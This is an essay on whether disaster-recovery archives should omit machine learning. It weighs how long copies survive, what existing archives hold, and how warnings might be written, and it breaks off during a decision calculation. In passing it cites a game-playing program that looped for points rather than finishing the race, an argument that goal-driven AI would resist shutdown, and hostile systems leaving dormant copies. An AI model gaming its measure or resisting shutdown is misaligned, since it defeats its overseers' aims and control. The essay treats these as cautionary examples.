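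### How long ordinary copies last

At first, the most useful surviving copies of this knowledge would be in people's memories. SlashData, a firm that surveys programmers, estimated that there were about 47 million of them at the start of 2025, or roughly one person in 175. If a collapse killed people regardless of occupation, about 570 of every 100,000 survivors could program, so a group of 10,000 would include about 57 programmers. Far fewer people have trained a neural network. If one programmer in a hundred has, which is only a guess, 100,000 survivors would include five or six of them, and 10,000 might include none.

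These people would have tacit knowledge that no textbook contains, but they would also have more urgent work, and their knowledge would be lost when they died unless they taught it or wrote it down. A programmer aged 30 at the collapse would probably be dead within 60 years, while Rodriguez's most hopeful estimate for getting from hunting and gathering back to industry was 100 years.

Textbooks last longer and exist in large numbers. More than 1,500 universities have taught from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Suppose each kept only one copy, and each copy had one chance in a thousand of lasting until somebody needed it. The chance that at least one would last is

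1 − 0.999¹⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 78%.

Cheap acidic paper turns brittle within 50 to 100 years, but in the late twentieth century many publishers switched to alkaline paper, which can last several hundred years in a dry room. In an abandoned library, a leaking roof would often ruin the books much sooner.

Digital copies are even more common and much less durable. Kiwix, a Swiss non-profit, packages websites into files for offline reading. Its copy of the English Wikipedia, including pictures, takes up a little over 100 gigabytes, fits on a memory card, and contains the articles on backpropagation and the Transformer. Software Heritage, a source code archive started in France, holds code from more than 300 million projects. The main free repository of machine learning papers would fit on one large hard drive.

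Without upkeep, most of these copies would disappear within a few decades. Flash memory stores data as trapped electric charge, which slowly leaks away. The industry standard requires a consumer drive at the end of its working life to hold its data for only a year without power at 30 °C, though a lightly used one may last a decade or more. A hard drive's motor can fail before its magnetic data fades. GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* puts the lifespan of CD-ROMs at a few decades and that of backup tapes at a nominal 30 years. People could preserve the files for longer by copying them to new disks, but only if they kept computers working the whole time.

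Chips can be very durable. The computers on the two Voyager space probes, launched in 1977, were still running more than 45 years later. On Earth, the first parts of a computer to fail are usually the batteries, the capacitors, or the flash memory that holds its start-up program. So a few machines might still work after 50 years, and hardly any after 100.

Salvaged AI chips could do a lot in that time. At 10¹⁵ operations a second each, a thousand H100s could complete the GPT-4 training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in

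(2 × 10²⁵) ÷ (1,000 × 10¹⁵) = 2 × 10⁷ seconds,

which is under eight months. They would draw about a megawatt, including cooling, and a small hydroelectric dam can supply that. A real run would take two or three times as long and would need fast connections between the chips, a huge collection of text, and people who knew how to keep it all going. But after a mild collapse, leaving chip-making out of an archive would do nothing to prevent such a run in the first couple of decades. A century later, the chips would be relics. Engineers could put one under an electron microscope and see how its makers had laid out the circuits, though not how they had made them.

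The table gives rough lifetimes without power or upkeep. For purpose-made archives, they are mostly the makers' own estimates.

| Carrier | Lifetime if nobody looks after it | After 10 years | After 100 years | After 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People who can program or train models | One lifetime | Many, unless very few people survive | None, except through their pupils | None |
| Printed textbooks | 50 to several hundred years, if dry | Plentiful | Some, in dry buildings | Very few, unless people recopy them |
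| Wikipedia, code and papers on ordinary disks | 1 to 30 years, occasionally more | Many | Almost none | None |
| Computers and AI chips | 10 to 50 years | Many, with repairs | Almost none that work | Relics |
| Downloaded AI models | As long as the disk | Many | Almost none | None |
| Purpose-made film, nickel or ceramic | 500 to over a million years | Nearly all | Most | Some |

If a collapse left many people alive and many buildings standing, an omission would achieve almost nothing for the first few decades. After a century, its effect would depend mainly on what survived in books and purpose-made archives.

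### Models that can teach

Unlike the other copies, a downloaded AI model can answer questions. Several companies publish the parameters of some of their models, known as open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded its Llama models more than a billion times, a count that includes repeat downloads. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released that August, runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

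Such a model is itself an AI and can also teach people how to build one. It can explain backpropagation to a beginner, write a short program that trains a small network and help find mistakes in the program. Survivors could also use it for distillation, training small models on its outputs without first having to build a large model themselves.

People have begun to put these models into survival kits. Project N.O.M.A.D., a free package from the company Crosstalk Solutions, turns an ordinary computer into an offline server with Wikipedia, school lessons, maps and a language model. Small sellers offer similar ready-made boxes, some with a model and some with only the documents. The programmer Simon Willison told MIT Technology Review in 2025 that an offline model was like "a weird, condensed, faulty version of Wikipedia" and might help him reboot society from a USB stick.

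He is right that small models sometimes give wrong answers that sound confident, and a survivor treating an infection may have no way to notice. Mistakes in machine learning are easier to catch, because a faulty training program usually fails visibly when someone runs it. The errors would therefore make the model less reliable for medical advice than for learning how to build another model.

Most of these kits are in private homes, and their owners chose the contents without consulting an archivist. The kits would matter for a decade or two, until their memory failed, and longer only if someone had kept copying the data.

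An archivist might want to provide an AI tutor that knows medicine and farming but nothing about AI. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers can keep a particular body of knowledge out of a model, though their subject was dangerous biology rather than AI. They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text with documents related to biological threats filtered out. The models trained on filtered text did much worse on questions about that material and about as well as the others on unrelated tests. Filtering added less than 1% to the training compute.

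The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to undo, even with up to 10,000 further steps of training on about 300 million word fragments of the missing material. That is about 600 long textbooks, assuming half a million fragments each. But a filtered model could use the missing information when the researchers included it in a question. A survivor with one textbook on the subject could therefore show it to the tutor and ask for help with the difficult parts.

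An archive project could afford to train such a model. The experiment used roughly 550 billion fragments of text for each one, which by the usual rule of thumb comes to

6 × (6.9 × 10⁹) × (5.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 2.3 × 10²² FLOP,

or about nine days on 30 H100s at full speed. I doubt the result would carry over well to AI, though. Dangerous biology is a fairly narrow subject, while machine learning shares its calculus, statistics and programming with much of what a tutor would have to teach. Running a language model also requires software that carries out its calculations, so anyone able to read the software could see how a Transformer works. The software needn't include the training procedure, but survivors who knew calculus could work that out again. An archive that contains any language model has therefore already given away one of the two ideas that account for most of the measured progress.

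### What existing archives hold

Someone compiling a new archive also has to consider what other archives already hold. On 2 February 2020, GitHub, a site where programmers share code, copied every active public project it hosted. Its partner Piql wrote the 21 terabytes of data to 186 reels of film, which went into a disused coal mine on Svalbard, an Arctic archipelago, that July (GitHub, 2020). According to Hackaday's *Why Did GitHub Ship All Our Software Off to the Arctic* (2020), the film is officially rated for 500 years but should last at least 1,000.

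The vault's makers have tried to help readers who have lost computing. Most of the data is compressed and coded as patterns of dots, which would be very tedious to decode by hand, but every reel begins with a readable guide in five languages. *Buried GitHub archival storage to last 1,000 years* (2020) quotes the guide as allowing for readers with "inferior computers to ours, or even no computers at all". GitHub prepared a separate collection for them called the Tech Tree, mostly existing books that people can read directly from the film. It covers microprocessors, networking, electronics, semiconductors and pre-industrial technology, and GitHub hopes it may help these readers recreate computers. *The GitHub Tech Tree*, from Arctic World Archive, which stores the film, describes it as an overview of everything modern software depends on. The collection comes with a 2020 copy of Wikipedia in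 five languages and the contents of Stack Overflow, a site where programmers answer each other's questions.

The Tech Tree is close to the archive that defenders of omission fear. TensorFlow and PyTorch, the main toolkits for training neural networks, were among the most popular projects on GitHub by early 2020, so the vault almost certainly has both, along with working code for Transformers. It probably lacks the rule that a model and its training text should grow in proportion, because researchers didn't publish it until 2022.

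Trained models are mostly missing too. According to GitHub's *Arctic Code Vault*, the snapshot left out binary files (files that aren't readable text) larger than 100 kilobytes, except in projects that at least 250 users had starred. GitHub also normally blocks files over 100 megabytes. At two bytes per parameter, a file of that size can hold 50 million parameters, less than a thousandth of a large language model. GitHub presumably excluded large binary files to save space, not for safety. Storing a large model on film would be easy now. The vault's reels hold about 113 gigabytes each, so a model with 100 billion parameters, at 200 gigabytes, would fit on two.

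GitHub's *FAQ* tells programmers that it cannot remove data already stored in the vault. Before the snapshot, programmers could keep their work out by opting out or making it private. GitHub has also given film copies of the 17,000 most popular and most depended-upon projects to three libraries on three continents. An algorithm chose the projects, and GitHub emphasises that it did not judge their significance or quality. The Internet Archive and Software Heritage keep further copies of GitHub's public code online.

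The Arch Mission Foundation, an American non-profit that wants to spread libraries across the solar system, favours including as much as possible. Its co-founder writes in *The Lunar Library* (Spivack, 2019) that it chose to err on the side of "over-sharing". The foundation mostly takes whole collections compiled by others and avoids judging each item. The Lunar Library is a stack of 25 thin nickel discs holding about 30 million pages, including the English Wikipedia and thousands of books on computers, electronics, semiconductors and related subjects. The top four discs carry 60,000 pages as tiny images readable with a microscope, including instructions for decoding the digital discs below.

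The lander carrying this library crashed on the Moon in 2019. UNC SILS's *A Library where the Buildings and Stacks are the Planets and Moons* reports that Spivack and others believe the discs survived. Another version arrived in February 2024 aboard the Odysseus lander, according to Long Now Foundation's *A Lunar Library*. Neither version would affect a recovery on Earth, because any society able to fetch a disc from the Moon would already have computers.

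The foundation's plans for Earth matter more. Spivack wants to put libraries in deep caves, under the sea and in underground vaults. Some would be in secret places that "even we plan to forget", so that no future finder, such as a tyrant, could hoard or destroy them all. This would also prevent anyone who later decided that the libraries were too dangerous from collecting them all.

Memory of Mankind is an archive of ceramic tablets in an Austrian salt mine. Its *What is MOM* states that the archive is not a backup of our knowledge, because any society able to find it will know at least as much as we do. The founders won't store all of Wikipedia, partly because the copy would soon be out of date and partly because they think it would be presumptuous. But they do collect PhD theses, which show how people gained their knowledge, and many recent theses are about machine learning, so an archive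 can include AI without anyone having decided to teach it.

The Long Now Foundation's Manual for Civilization has the most selective method. It aims for about 3,500 books, and one of its four categories covers technical knowledge and how to build things. The foundation's *Manual for Civilization Begins* describes a process of taking nominations from members and guests, then asking supporters to choose repeatedly between two books. The organisers also hoped to hold events where people could argue for adding or removing a book. Someone worried about AI could therefore try to have a textbook removed. But the Internet Archive agreed to keep a digital backup, and the printed collection is in a San Francisco bar, where it is no better protected than other books.

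Kiwix offers smaller selections of Wikipedia by subject, including medicine and computing, so its users can easily leave computing out. They normally do so to save space.

None of these organisations, in explaining how it chooses material, gives a rule for leaving out knowledge that survivors could misuse. The Arch Mission Foundation's subject list includes genetics and military science. Memory of Mankind shows the most concern about hazards, but it responds by adding information, recording the locations of nuclear and toxic waste so that future people can avoid them. In practice, the existing policy is to include dangerous knowledge, mostly because nobody has considered leaving it out.

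### One surviving copy is enough

Even if the makers of archives did consider it, nearly all of them would have to agree. Suppose there are 20 archives. Each leaves out machine learning with probability 0.9, and each has a 0.5 chance of surviving. The chance that a particular archive both survives and carries the knowledge is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

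The omission would fail about two times in three even if nine in ten makers adopted it. To reduce the chance of failure to 10%, each maker would have to be about 99% likely to leave the subject out. These estimates exclude textbooks, disks and people, which could also preserve the knowledge.

One archivist's decision could still make a difference in this example. If one archivist leaves out machine learning and the other 19 behave as before, the chance that a copy survives is 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 0.62. If that archivist includes it, the chance rises to 0.81. But this difference depends on the others mostly leaving it out. If each of the 19 instead includes it with probability 0.9, the chance is above 0.9999 whatever the last archivist does. Judging by what GitHub, the Arch Mission Foundation and Kiwix have already stored, the real situation is much closer to this second case.

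The calculation assumes that archives survive or perish independently, which is doubtful. A war that destroys one library may destroy many. If all 20 archives survived together half the time and all perished together the other half, the chance would be

0.5 × (1 − 0.9²⁰) ≈ 0.44.

Many archives also share content because they copy Wikipedia. In principle, Wikipedia's editors could keep a subject out of all future copies by removing it from the site. They would be unlikely to try, since Wikipedia's purpose is to make knowledge available, and the removal would not affect copies people already have.

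A community can also learn only from the archives it can reach. If it finds just two of the surviving archives, and each has a 10% chance of covering machine learning, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. An omission could therefore hold locally for generations. It would be much less likely to hold by the time anyone could build advanced AI, because regions would be trading with each other by then and travellers would have had many chances to find another archive or buy a book from someone who had found one.

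### Two attempts to withhold published science

Governments have struggled to keep dangerous knowledge out of print even when society was working normally and only a single manuscript was involved. In 1979, *The Progressive*, an American political magazine, planned to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, had worked this out from interviews, plant tours and published sources. The government argued that the law made such information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, wherever it came from. In March, a federal judge, Robert Warren, stopped the magazine from publishing the article.

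Other copies soon appeared. During the case, a researcher helping the defence found a report on thermonuclear weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Staff had declassified it by mistake. Then Charles Hansen, a programmer who collected documents about nuclear weapons, wrote his own account of the design in a letter to a senator and sent copies to newspapers. The *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue.

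The court had delayed publication by about half a year, and the publicity had produced at least one rival account. The attempt to block publication may not be a reason for an archivist to worry, since nobody has shown that Morland's article helped any country build a hydrogen bomb. The article described the basic idea, but a country would also have needed an atomic bomb to set off the weapon and a great deal of practical skill.

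The second attempt concerned bird flu. In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin altered the H5N1 virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. That December, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the American government, recommended that the journals publish the results without the details needed to repeat the work.

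The plan was to give the full papers only to people with a good reason to see them, such as scientists watching for similar mutations in wild viruses. But nobody had a workable way to decide who qualified or to stop them from passing the papers on. In February 2012, a group of mostly flu experts convened by the World Health Organization recommended full publication. The American board examined revised versions in March and reversed its advice, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

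The researchers had also agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year, longer than the papers were withheld. Unlike a pause in laboratory work, publication can't be reversed.

These cases probably make secrecy look weaker than it is, because a secret that holds doesn't become a famous case. GCHQ kept its work on encryption secret for more than two decades, and Ted Taylor never published his crude bomb design. But the people who tried to withhold the articles on the hydrogen bomb and bird flu knew the authors and could act before publication. No archivist has those advantages. Machine learning is already in textbooks, software and millions of downloaded files, and an archivist has no authority over any of them.

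### When an omission could hold

A collapse, unlike a court, can destroy most of the copies. The longer it lasts, the more copies become unreadable, until only the best-made books and purpose-made archives remain. The makers of a durable archive would then have real influence over what people can read. They would also have this influence if very few people survived, since a group of 10,000 might include nobody who had trained a model and might have no way to search distant libraries.

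A long collapse can also make a surviving copy useless for centuries. In the tenth century, a scribe in Constantinople copied a work in which Archimedes used methods close to calculus. In the thirteenth, somebody scraped the parchment and wrote prayers over it. Nobody has found another copy. The Danish scholar Johan Heiberg recognised the text in 1906, more than 200 years after Newton and Leibniz invented calculus without it. A reel of film in an Arctic mine could also go unread if people forgot the mine or couldn't read the languages on the reel.

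After an AI catastrophe, survivors might also destroy copies on purpose, smashing computers and burning textbooks while the danger was fresh in their minds. An archive that left out AI would then fit with what they wanted. The history of book burning suggests they would miss some copies. According to the historian Sima Qian, China's first emperor ordered people in 213 BC to burn histories and classics but let them keep books on medicine, divination and farming. The scholar Fu Sheng hid a copy of the *Book of Documents* in a wall and later recovered 29 chapters. Survivors would be trying to suppress a much more widely copied subject, but nearly everyone who remembered the disaster might support them.

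So an omission is most likely to hold if a collapse lasts several centuries, leaves few people, and ends with the Arctic vault, or the knowledge of how to find it, being lost. That combination could happen, but it is a small part of what an archivist has to plan for. Recovery would also take longest in this case, and survivors would most need the rest of the archive, though they could do without machine learning for most of that time.

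After 1,000 years, the film may have decayed. An archivist using nickel or quartz can still expect readers that far in the future and, unlike someone carving stone, has room to include machine learning. Here too, other people may already have decided whether to include it. GitHub's *Our Approach* describes a plan with Microsoft to write all of GitHub's active public projects into quartz glass that should last more than 10,000 years. By 2020, they had stored 6,000 of the most popular ones this way as a trial.

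## Ways to include the knowledge with safeguards

Other copies of this knowledge will probably exist, so one archivist usually can't decide whether survivors ever learn about machine learning. But the archivist can influence what survivors learn first and what they know about the dangers by the time they could build advanced AI.

### Medicine first, and no shortcuts to AI

The simplest safeguard is the order of the contents. An archive can begin with medicine, farming and energy, give them most of its space, and leave AI to a short entry near the end. Survivors would lose almost nothing, because they would need those subjects first anyway.

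Putting the AI material last is a weak barrier on its own, since anyone can turn to the last chapter. It matters more which shortcuts the archive includes. A drink of clean water, sugar and salt in the right proportions keeps most people with cholera alive. The ingredients had been available for centuries, but doctors didn't show that the treatment worked until the 1960s. One page about it could save many lives in the first year after a collapse. The equivalent for AI would be a page explaining that very large Transformers trained on text become broadly capable.

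An archivist could include every shortcut to health and food but none to AI. The entry on machine learning might describe the cheque readers of the 1990s without listing the methods that worked best on large machines. The archive would also leave out prepared training text and trained models. It would have to omit shortcuts to advanced chips too, because survivors who gained fast chips quickly but worked out AI slowly would build up a compute overhang. Even then, good chapters on electricity and computing would help survivors reach AI sooner, whether or not they mentioned it.

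Making fewer copies of the later volumes would give the order more force. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of reaching people who can use it. With 1,000 copies of the medical volume, 100 of the industrial one and 10 of the one on AI, the chances that at least one copy of each gets through are

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.996%, 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, and 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%.

Nine times out of ten, though, this has the same result as leaving AI out, including the loss of whatever the volume would have taught about AI's dangers.

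### Marking or forgetting nuclear waste

People have argued for decades about whether to warn future generations of buried nuclear waste. The Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico stores waste from the American nuclear weapons programme 657 metres underground, and its planners had to consider the next 10,000 years. *Expert Judgment on Markers to Deter Inadvertent Human Intrusion into the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant* (Trauth, Hora and Guzowski, 1993) describes how two teams of experts designed markers to stop anyone from drilling into the waste by mistake.

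An earlier panel had imagined the societies that might live nearby. Two of its four teams advised leaving the site unmarked so that it wouldn't attract curious visitors. One of the marker teams disagreed because companies were already mining and producing oil in the area, so people had reasons to dig there even if the site was unmarked.

Survivors would have other reasons to work on AI. A company improving its translation software might train larger and larger models without knowing they could become dangerous, much as an oil company might drill into buried waste it didn't know about. A warning would be most useful to people like these, who might build advanced AI without meaning to.

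The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency also came down against silence. In NEA's *Preservation of Records, Knowledge and Memory (RK&M) Across Generations* (2019), the final report of a seven-year project, the agency describes an older approach in many countries, which was to keep repositories apart from society and let people forget them. It gives three reasons not to rely on this:

- Nobody can make future people forget.
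- People who have forgotten the waste can't make informed decisions about it.
- Forgetting conflicts with radiation protection and, for some materials, with the safeguards that keep track of what could go into a bomb.

The first two apply directly to AI. The third applies if a hostile system might have left dormant copies behind, since people can't watch for something they have forgotten.

The comparison with waste has two limits. Trauth and colleagues assume that people who know what lies below will leave it alone, which is reasonable for waste that hardly anyone wants. Readers who learned that AI had designed medicines and won wars might want it more, so a warning about AI is likely to deter fewer people than a warning about waste. The case for silence is also stronger for AI, because the waste is already in the ground, whereas survivors would have to build a new AI system before it could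 hurt them.

Even for waste, officials don't rely entirely on warnings. The American rules assume that markers can make accidental drilling less likely but can never rule it out. In 1998, regulators refused to let the repository's operators assume that markers and records would cut the likelihood of intrusion by 99% for the first 700 years, because the operators hadn't derived the figure through a formal process of expert judgment.

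### What a warning gives away

Anyone who reads a warning about AI learns that people once built it, the kind of hint that the physicists in the Nth Country Experiment found useful. The hint wouldn't help people who had lived through an AI catastrophe, because they would already know AI was possible, but it might help their great-great-grandchildren.

The amount of detail also matters. The New Mexico designs used a scale of messages that the anthropologist David Givens, a member of one of the marker teams, had proposed in 1982. An archivist could grade a warning about AI in a similar way:

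| Level | At the waste site | In a recovery archive | What readers learn about building AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rudimentary | Something made by people is here | People once built machines that could reason and plan | That it is possible |
| Cautionary | It is dangerous | Their makers feared losing control of them, or did lose it | That it is powerful |
| Basic | What, why, when, where, who and how | What people asked the systems to do, what went wrong and what stopped it | How such systems behave |
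| Complex | Detailed records, tables, maps and diagrams | Technical studies of the failures | Much of the method |

Most of the benefit of a warning probably comes from the basic level, which an archivist can write without explaining how to train a model. In 2016, for example, OpenAI described a program that had learned to play a boat-racing game by trying to score points. It could score more by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly than by finishing the race, so it never finished. Readers can see that the program maximised what its makers had measured rather than what they wanted.

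Readers could learn the general lesson from examples that don't involve computers. In 1902, French officials in Hanoi paid a bounty for rats' tails, and soon found that people were cutting off the tails and letting the rats go to breed. Stories like this reveal nothing about AI, although readers who had never heard of AI might not see how to apply them to a machine.

### Recording a catastrophe that has not happened yet

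An archivist working today doesn't know what will cause the next collapse. If an archive blamed AI for the collapse but its readers knew that an asteroid had caused it, they would have good reason to doubt the rest of the archive. A warning about AI therefore has to be conditional. It can describe what people feared when they compiled the archive, how AI systems had already failed, and what signs would suggest that AI was responsible.

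The warning also has to be narrow. One of the marker teams wanted to mark only the ground directly above the waste, although the repository's boundary encloses 16 square miles. If the markers covered a larger area, people might drill away from the waste, find nothing unusual, and stop believing the other messages. Similarly, if an archive called all computing dangerous, people who built a harmless calculator might stop believing its other warnings.

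The survivors would have to record what happened. An archivist can make this easier by including blank pages of durable material, instructions for making ink, and a list of questions, such as what the system was for, who noticed a problem and what they did, and which machines might still be dangerous. The other marker team planned something similar on a smaller scale, leaving space on its markers for later people to add the message in their own language.

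Survivors' warnings can work, as the "tsunami stones" on Japan's coast show. After a tsunami devastated the village of Aneyoshi in 1896, its people rebuilt in the same place. After another in 1933, they moved uphill and put up a stone that says, in translation, "Do not build any homes below this point". NEA notes that people credit the stone with saving the village in 1960 and 2011. Elsewhere, many people ignored such stones or didn't know about them. The stones worked best where schools taught children about tsunamis and where stories, ceremonies and place names kept the memory alive.

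Tsunamis also recur every few decades, which renews the lesson. A warning about AI might have to last a century or more with nothing to confirm it, and by then a story about machines that turned on their makers could sound like a myth. The agency notes that warnings at the pyramids did not keep people out, and suggests that fear of radiation might also come to look like superstition. One American design would have covered the New Mexico site with giant spikes to create dread. The agency recommends informing people instead of scaring them, which seems right for AI too, since readers are more likely to take a danger seriously if they understand how it arises.

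The agency suggests that each repository have a summary of about 40 pages, written for non-specialists and kept in many places. The summary would direct readers to a larger set of essential records in selected archives. A warning about AI could use the same arrangement, with the summary in every copy of the archive and the technical studies in only a few.

### Preserving alignment research

Somebody in the effective altruism community has proposed storing existing alignment research so that it would survive a global catastrophe. The plan is for a collapse that comes before advanced AI. Such a collapse might stop AI development for decades or centuries, and people could use the time to continue the theoretical side of alignment research. The proposal would start from a dataset that programmers were already compiling and would pay people around the world to keep "backup kits" somewhere safe.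 It compares five media and suggests using several of them together:

| Medium | Estimated lifetime | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | 500 years or more in good conditions | Depends on the quality of the paper and ink |
| CDs | Perhaps 50 years | May decay before people can read them again |
| DOTS, a very stable tape | 200 to 2,000 years or more | May not be for sale |
| Film in the Arctic World Archive | 1,000 years or more | Hard to reach in the meantime |
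| Quartz glass | 10,000 years or more | Needs advanced equipment to read |

The proposal also includes havens where alignment researchers could keep working. Organisers would buy the sites beforehand, settle some people there, and arrange transport for the researchers they most wanted to save. The havens would need land or fishing good enough to produce a surplus, and rules against taking in more people than they could feed.

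A haven's output would probably be small. In many pre-industrial societies, about four people in five worked on the land. At that rate, a haven with 200 working adults could spare 40 from farming, and those 40 would also have to be its builders, doctors and teachers.

Readers might not understand much of the research if the archive left out machine learning. Anyone who could follow a careful argument would understand some of the theory, such as why a machine with almost any goal has a reason to avoid being switched off: it can't reach the goal once it is off. Much of the rest is about particular training methods or the inner workings of particular models. In the interview that Wiblin and Harris published, Christiano said that his team at OpenAI was working on two approaches, one of which has AI systems debate each other while people judge the answers. He said much of the previous year's work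 had gone into building the capacity to test these ideas, which included scaling up language models. A haven without computers couldn't do that, and readers who had never heard of a language model would struggle to follow the results.

Alignment research would not stay separate from AI development either. A paper on how a Transformer works inside has to describe the Transformer. Some alignment methods also make AI more useful, such as training a model on people's judgments of which of its answers are better. OpenAI's researchers reported in 2022 that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Getting better answers from a model less than a hundredth of the size would greatly help survivors trying to build AI with few chips. An archivist who cut machine learning but kept a complete collection of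 alignment papers would pass on much of what they meant to remove.

The research may also be wrong. Christiano said in 2019 that his picture of alignment had changed enormously in six years because many of his earlier conclusions were mistaken. He used to think an AI system would need to understand exactly what people want over the very long term, but had come to think it might be enough for the system to respect their short-term preferences and let them correct its course. An archive sealed in 2013 would have preserved the earlier view. After an AI catastrophe, survivors would also have to work out whether the preserved research had failed or the people building AI had ignored it.

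A selection therefore makes more sense than the whole dataset. Descriptions of failures and the more abstract arguments can stand alone if the archivist dates them and notes where experts disagreed. The technical papers belong with the machine learning material, and an archivist who includes either has little reason to leave out the other.

### Seals, custodians and split holdings

Staged access means letting readers reach some parts of an archive only later or only when they meet a set condition. The simplest condition is a date. In 1970, the makers of a time capsule at Osaka Castle buried two identical versions, meant to last 5,000 years. One was to be opened in 2000 and every 100 years after that, which lets people check and preserve its contents and gives them a reason to remember it. But nobody knows when a collapse will happen, and people could break into a sealed section before its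 date. A section due to open in 2300 might open 50 years before the collapse, in which case the seal would have protected nobody, or so long after it that survivors had already built AI without the safety material inside.

Custodians could release the knowledge when they judged that people were ready, instead of on a fixed date. In 1984, the linguist Thomas Sebeok proposed an "atomic priesthood" of scientists and scholars who would know the truth about a nuclear waste site and choose their own successors. The priesthood would spread legends to keep everyone else away. Sebeok also suggested planning no more than three generations ahead and updating the message along the way, which would be good advice for any archive that people maintain.

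A priesthood guarding AI would be much more dangerous than one guarding waste. Its members would have knowledge that could make them powerful, and nobody outside could check whether they were using it. They might also lose it. For centuries, the Byzantine Empire kept secret the recipe for Greek fire, a liquid that burned on water. In 812, the Bulgarians captured some of the liquid and 36 devices for spraying it, but they seem never to have used them. The secrecy worked, but nobody today knows the recipe for certain.

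Splitting the knowledge between several communities would prevent any one of them from using it alone. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to do this. To let any two of ten holders recover a secret number, the person dividing it draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, then gives each holder a different point elsewhere on the line. Any two holders can draw the line through their points and find the number, but one point alone reveals nothing because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. With more complicated curves, recovery can require three holders, or eight. The archive could encrypt a chapter with the number as its key, though readers would need a computer to decrypt it.

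A split archive can easily become unreadable. If each of ten shares has an even chance of surviving, the chance that enough survive is 95% if readers need three, 62% if they need five and 5% if they need eight. But requiring fewer shares makes it easier for one group to collect enough to read the archive. A powerful community could also take its neighbours' shares by force, so splitting the archive might cause the kind of conflict it was supposed to prevent.

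### Whether technical ability shows readiness

An archivist can also use a medium that people can read only with advanced equipment, such as quartz glass. This needs no guards and works whenever the collapse happens. Archivists can choose how advanced the equipment must be. Tiny printed pages need only a microscope, which people had in the seventeenth century, while digital data needs a computer. But a medium could be too hard to read. Microsoft's system for reading its quartz glass uses machine learning, so survivors who copied that system would already have the knowledge the archivist wanted to delay, although they might find another way to read the glass.

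Technical ability is poor evidence that a society would use AI carefully. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. If an earlier civilization had left instructions for nuclear weapons that only the most capable chemists could read, Nazi Germany might have read them first.

If reading an archive requires advanced technology, whichever society is ahead in a race will be able to read it first. A society that could read it five years before its rival would have sole access for those years, and the rival would have a reason to hurry. The archive could instead be split among several communities that must cooperate to use it. Their cooperation would be somewhat better evidence of readiness than technical ability, but leaders can be on good terms and still not know how to control an AI system.

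A technical barrier is more useful for delivering warnings. An archivist could put the account of AI's failures in a digital format and leave machine learning out of that section. People could then read it at about the time they built computers, when they would need it, and earlier readers would get no hint from it. The first readers wouldn't have to be wise, because the section would contain little that a reckless society could misuse. The warning would fail if nobody read it, so the chapters on building computers should mention the section.

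### Disclosed and concealed gaps

An archivist who leaves something out has to decide whether to tell readers. A notice can explain what is missing and why. To hide the gap, the archivist would have to remove every reference to the subject, including index entries, passages in histories and mentions in books on other topics.

Concealment is hard to do well because people can learn from what is left out. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing work on nuclear fission. He concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin urging him to start a bomb project. Survivors who compared an archive with a few scavenged magazines from the 2020s could similarly notice that the archive never mentioned AI.

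If readers discovered a hidden gap, they might stop trusting the rest of the archive. Trauth and colleagues report that one of the marker teams insisted on truthful messages partly for this reason, since people who found one false statement might not believe any of the others. A preface that called the archive complete would be a lie, even though leaving something out isn't. The damage could be worst in medicine. Readers can soon check many practical instructions themselves, but they have to take advice about vaccines largely on trust until they have seen many people benefit. If they rejected that advice after finding the gap, people could die centuries before the disaster the gap was meant to prevent.

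The chance that someone discovers the gap also grows with time. If each generation had a 10% chance of discovering it, the chance of discovery within ten generations would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. After a mild collapse, discovery would be almost certain because many people would remember AI. A notice would reveal almost nothing in that case, so the archivist would have no reason to hide the gap.

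Concealing the omission makes most sense after a long and severe collapse, when a notice of it might be the only remaining hint that AI was possible. Even then, a notice would weaken the charge of paternalism and let readers look for the missing material or prepare for what they might discover. But it could also tempt people. NEA's rule of thumb is that the more something is hidden, the more people want to get to it, and this applies to gaps readers have been told about as well as those they suspect.

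A vaguer notice, stating only that the makers had left out some knowledge they considered dangerous, would avoid some of this, but readers might then suspect gaps in subjects the makers had covered honestly. Alternatively, the makers could put the full explanation in the volume on computing and not claim elsewhere that the archive is complete. Farmers and doctors would have little reason to read that volume, and the people most able to fill the gap would learn what was missing before they began.

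## Working the decision for a particular archive

An archivist who has considered the losses, the delay, the surviving copies and the safeguards still has to combine them into a decision. A rough calculation can help, even though nobody knows the right numbers to put into it. The archivist can use it to see which guesses matter most and how much harm an omission could do and still be worthwhile.

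### The calculation

Take two versions of an archive that are identical except that one leaves out a particular body of knowledge. Score each by the chance that its readers rebuild an industrial society and then develop advanced AI without a catastrophe. This takes five guesses:

- f, the chance that recovery fails even with the complete archive
- c, the extra chance of failure that the omission adds
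- r₁, the chance that rebuilt AI ends in catastrophe if the archive includes the knowledge
- r₀, the same chance if the archive leaves it out and the omission holds
- h, the chance that the omission holds, meaning that no surviving copy supplies the knowledge before survivors could use it to build advanced AI

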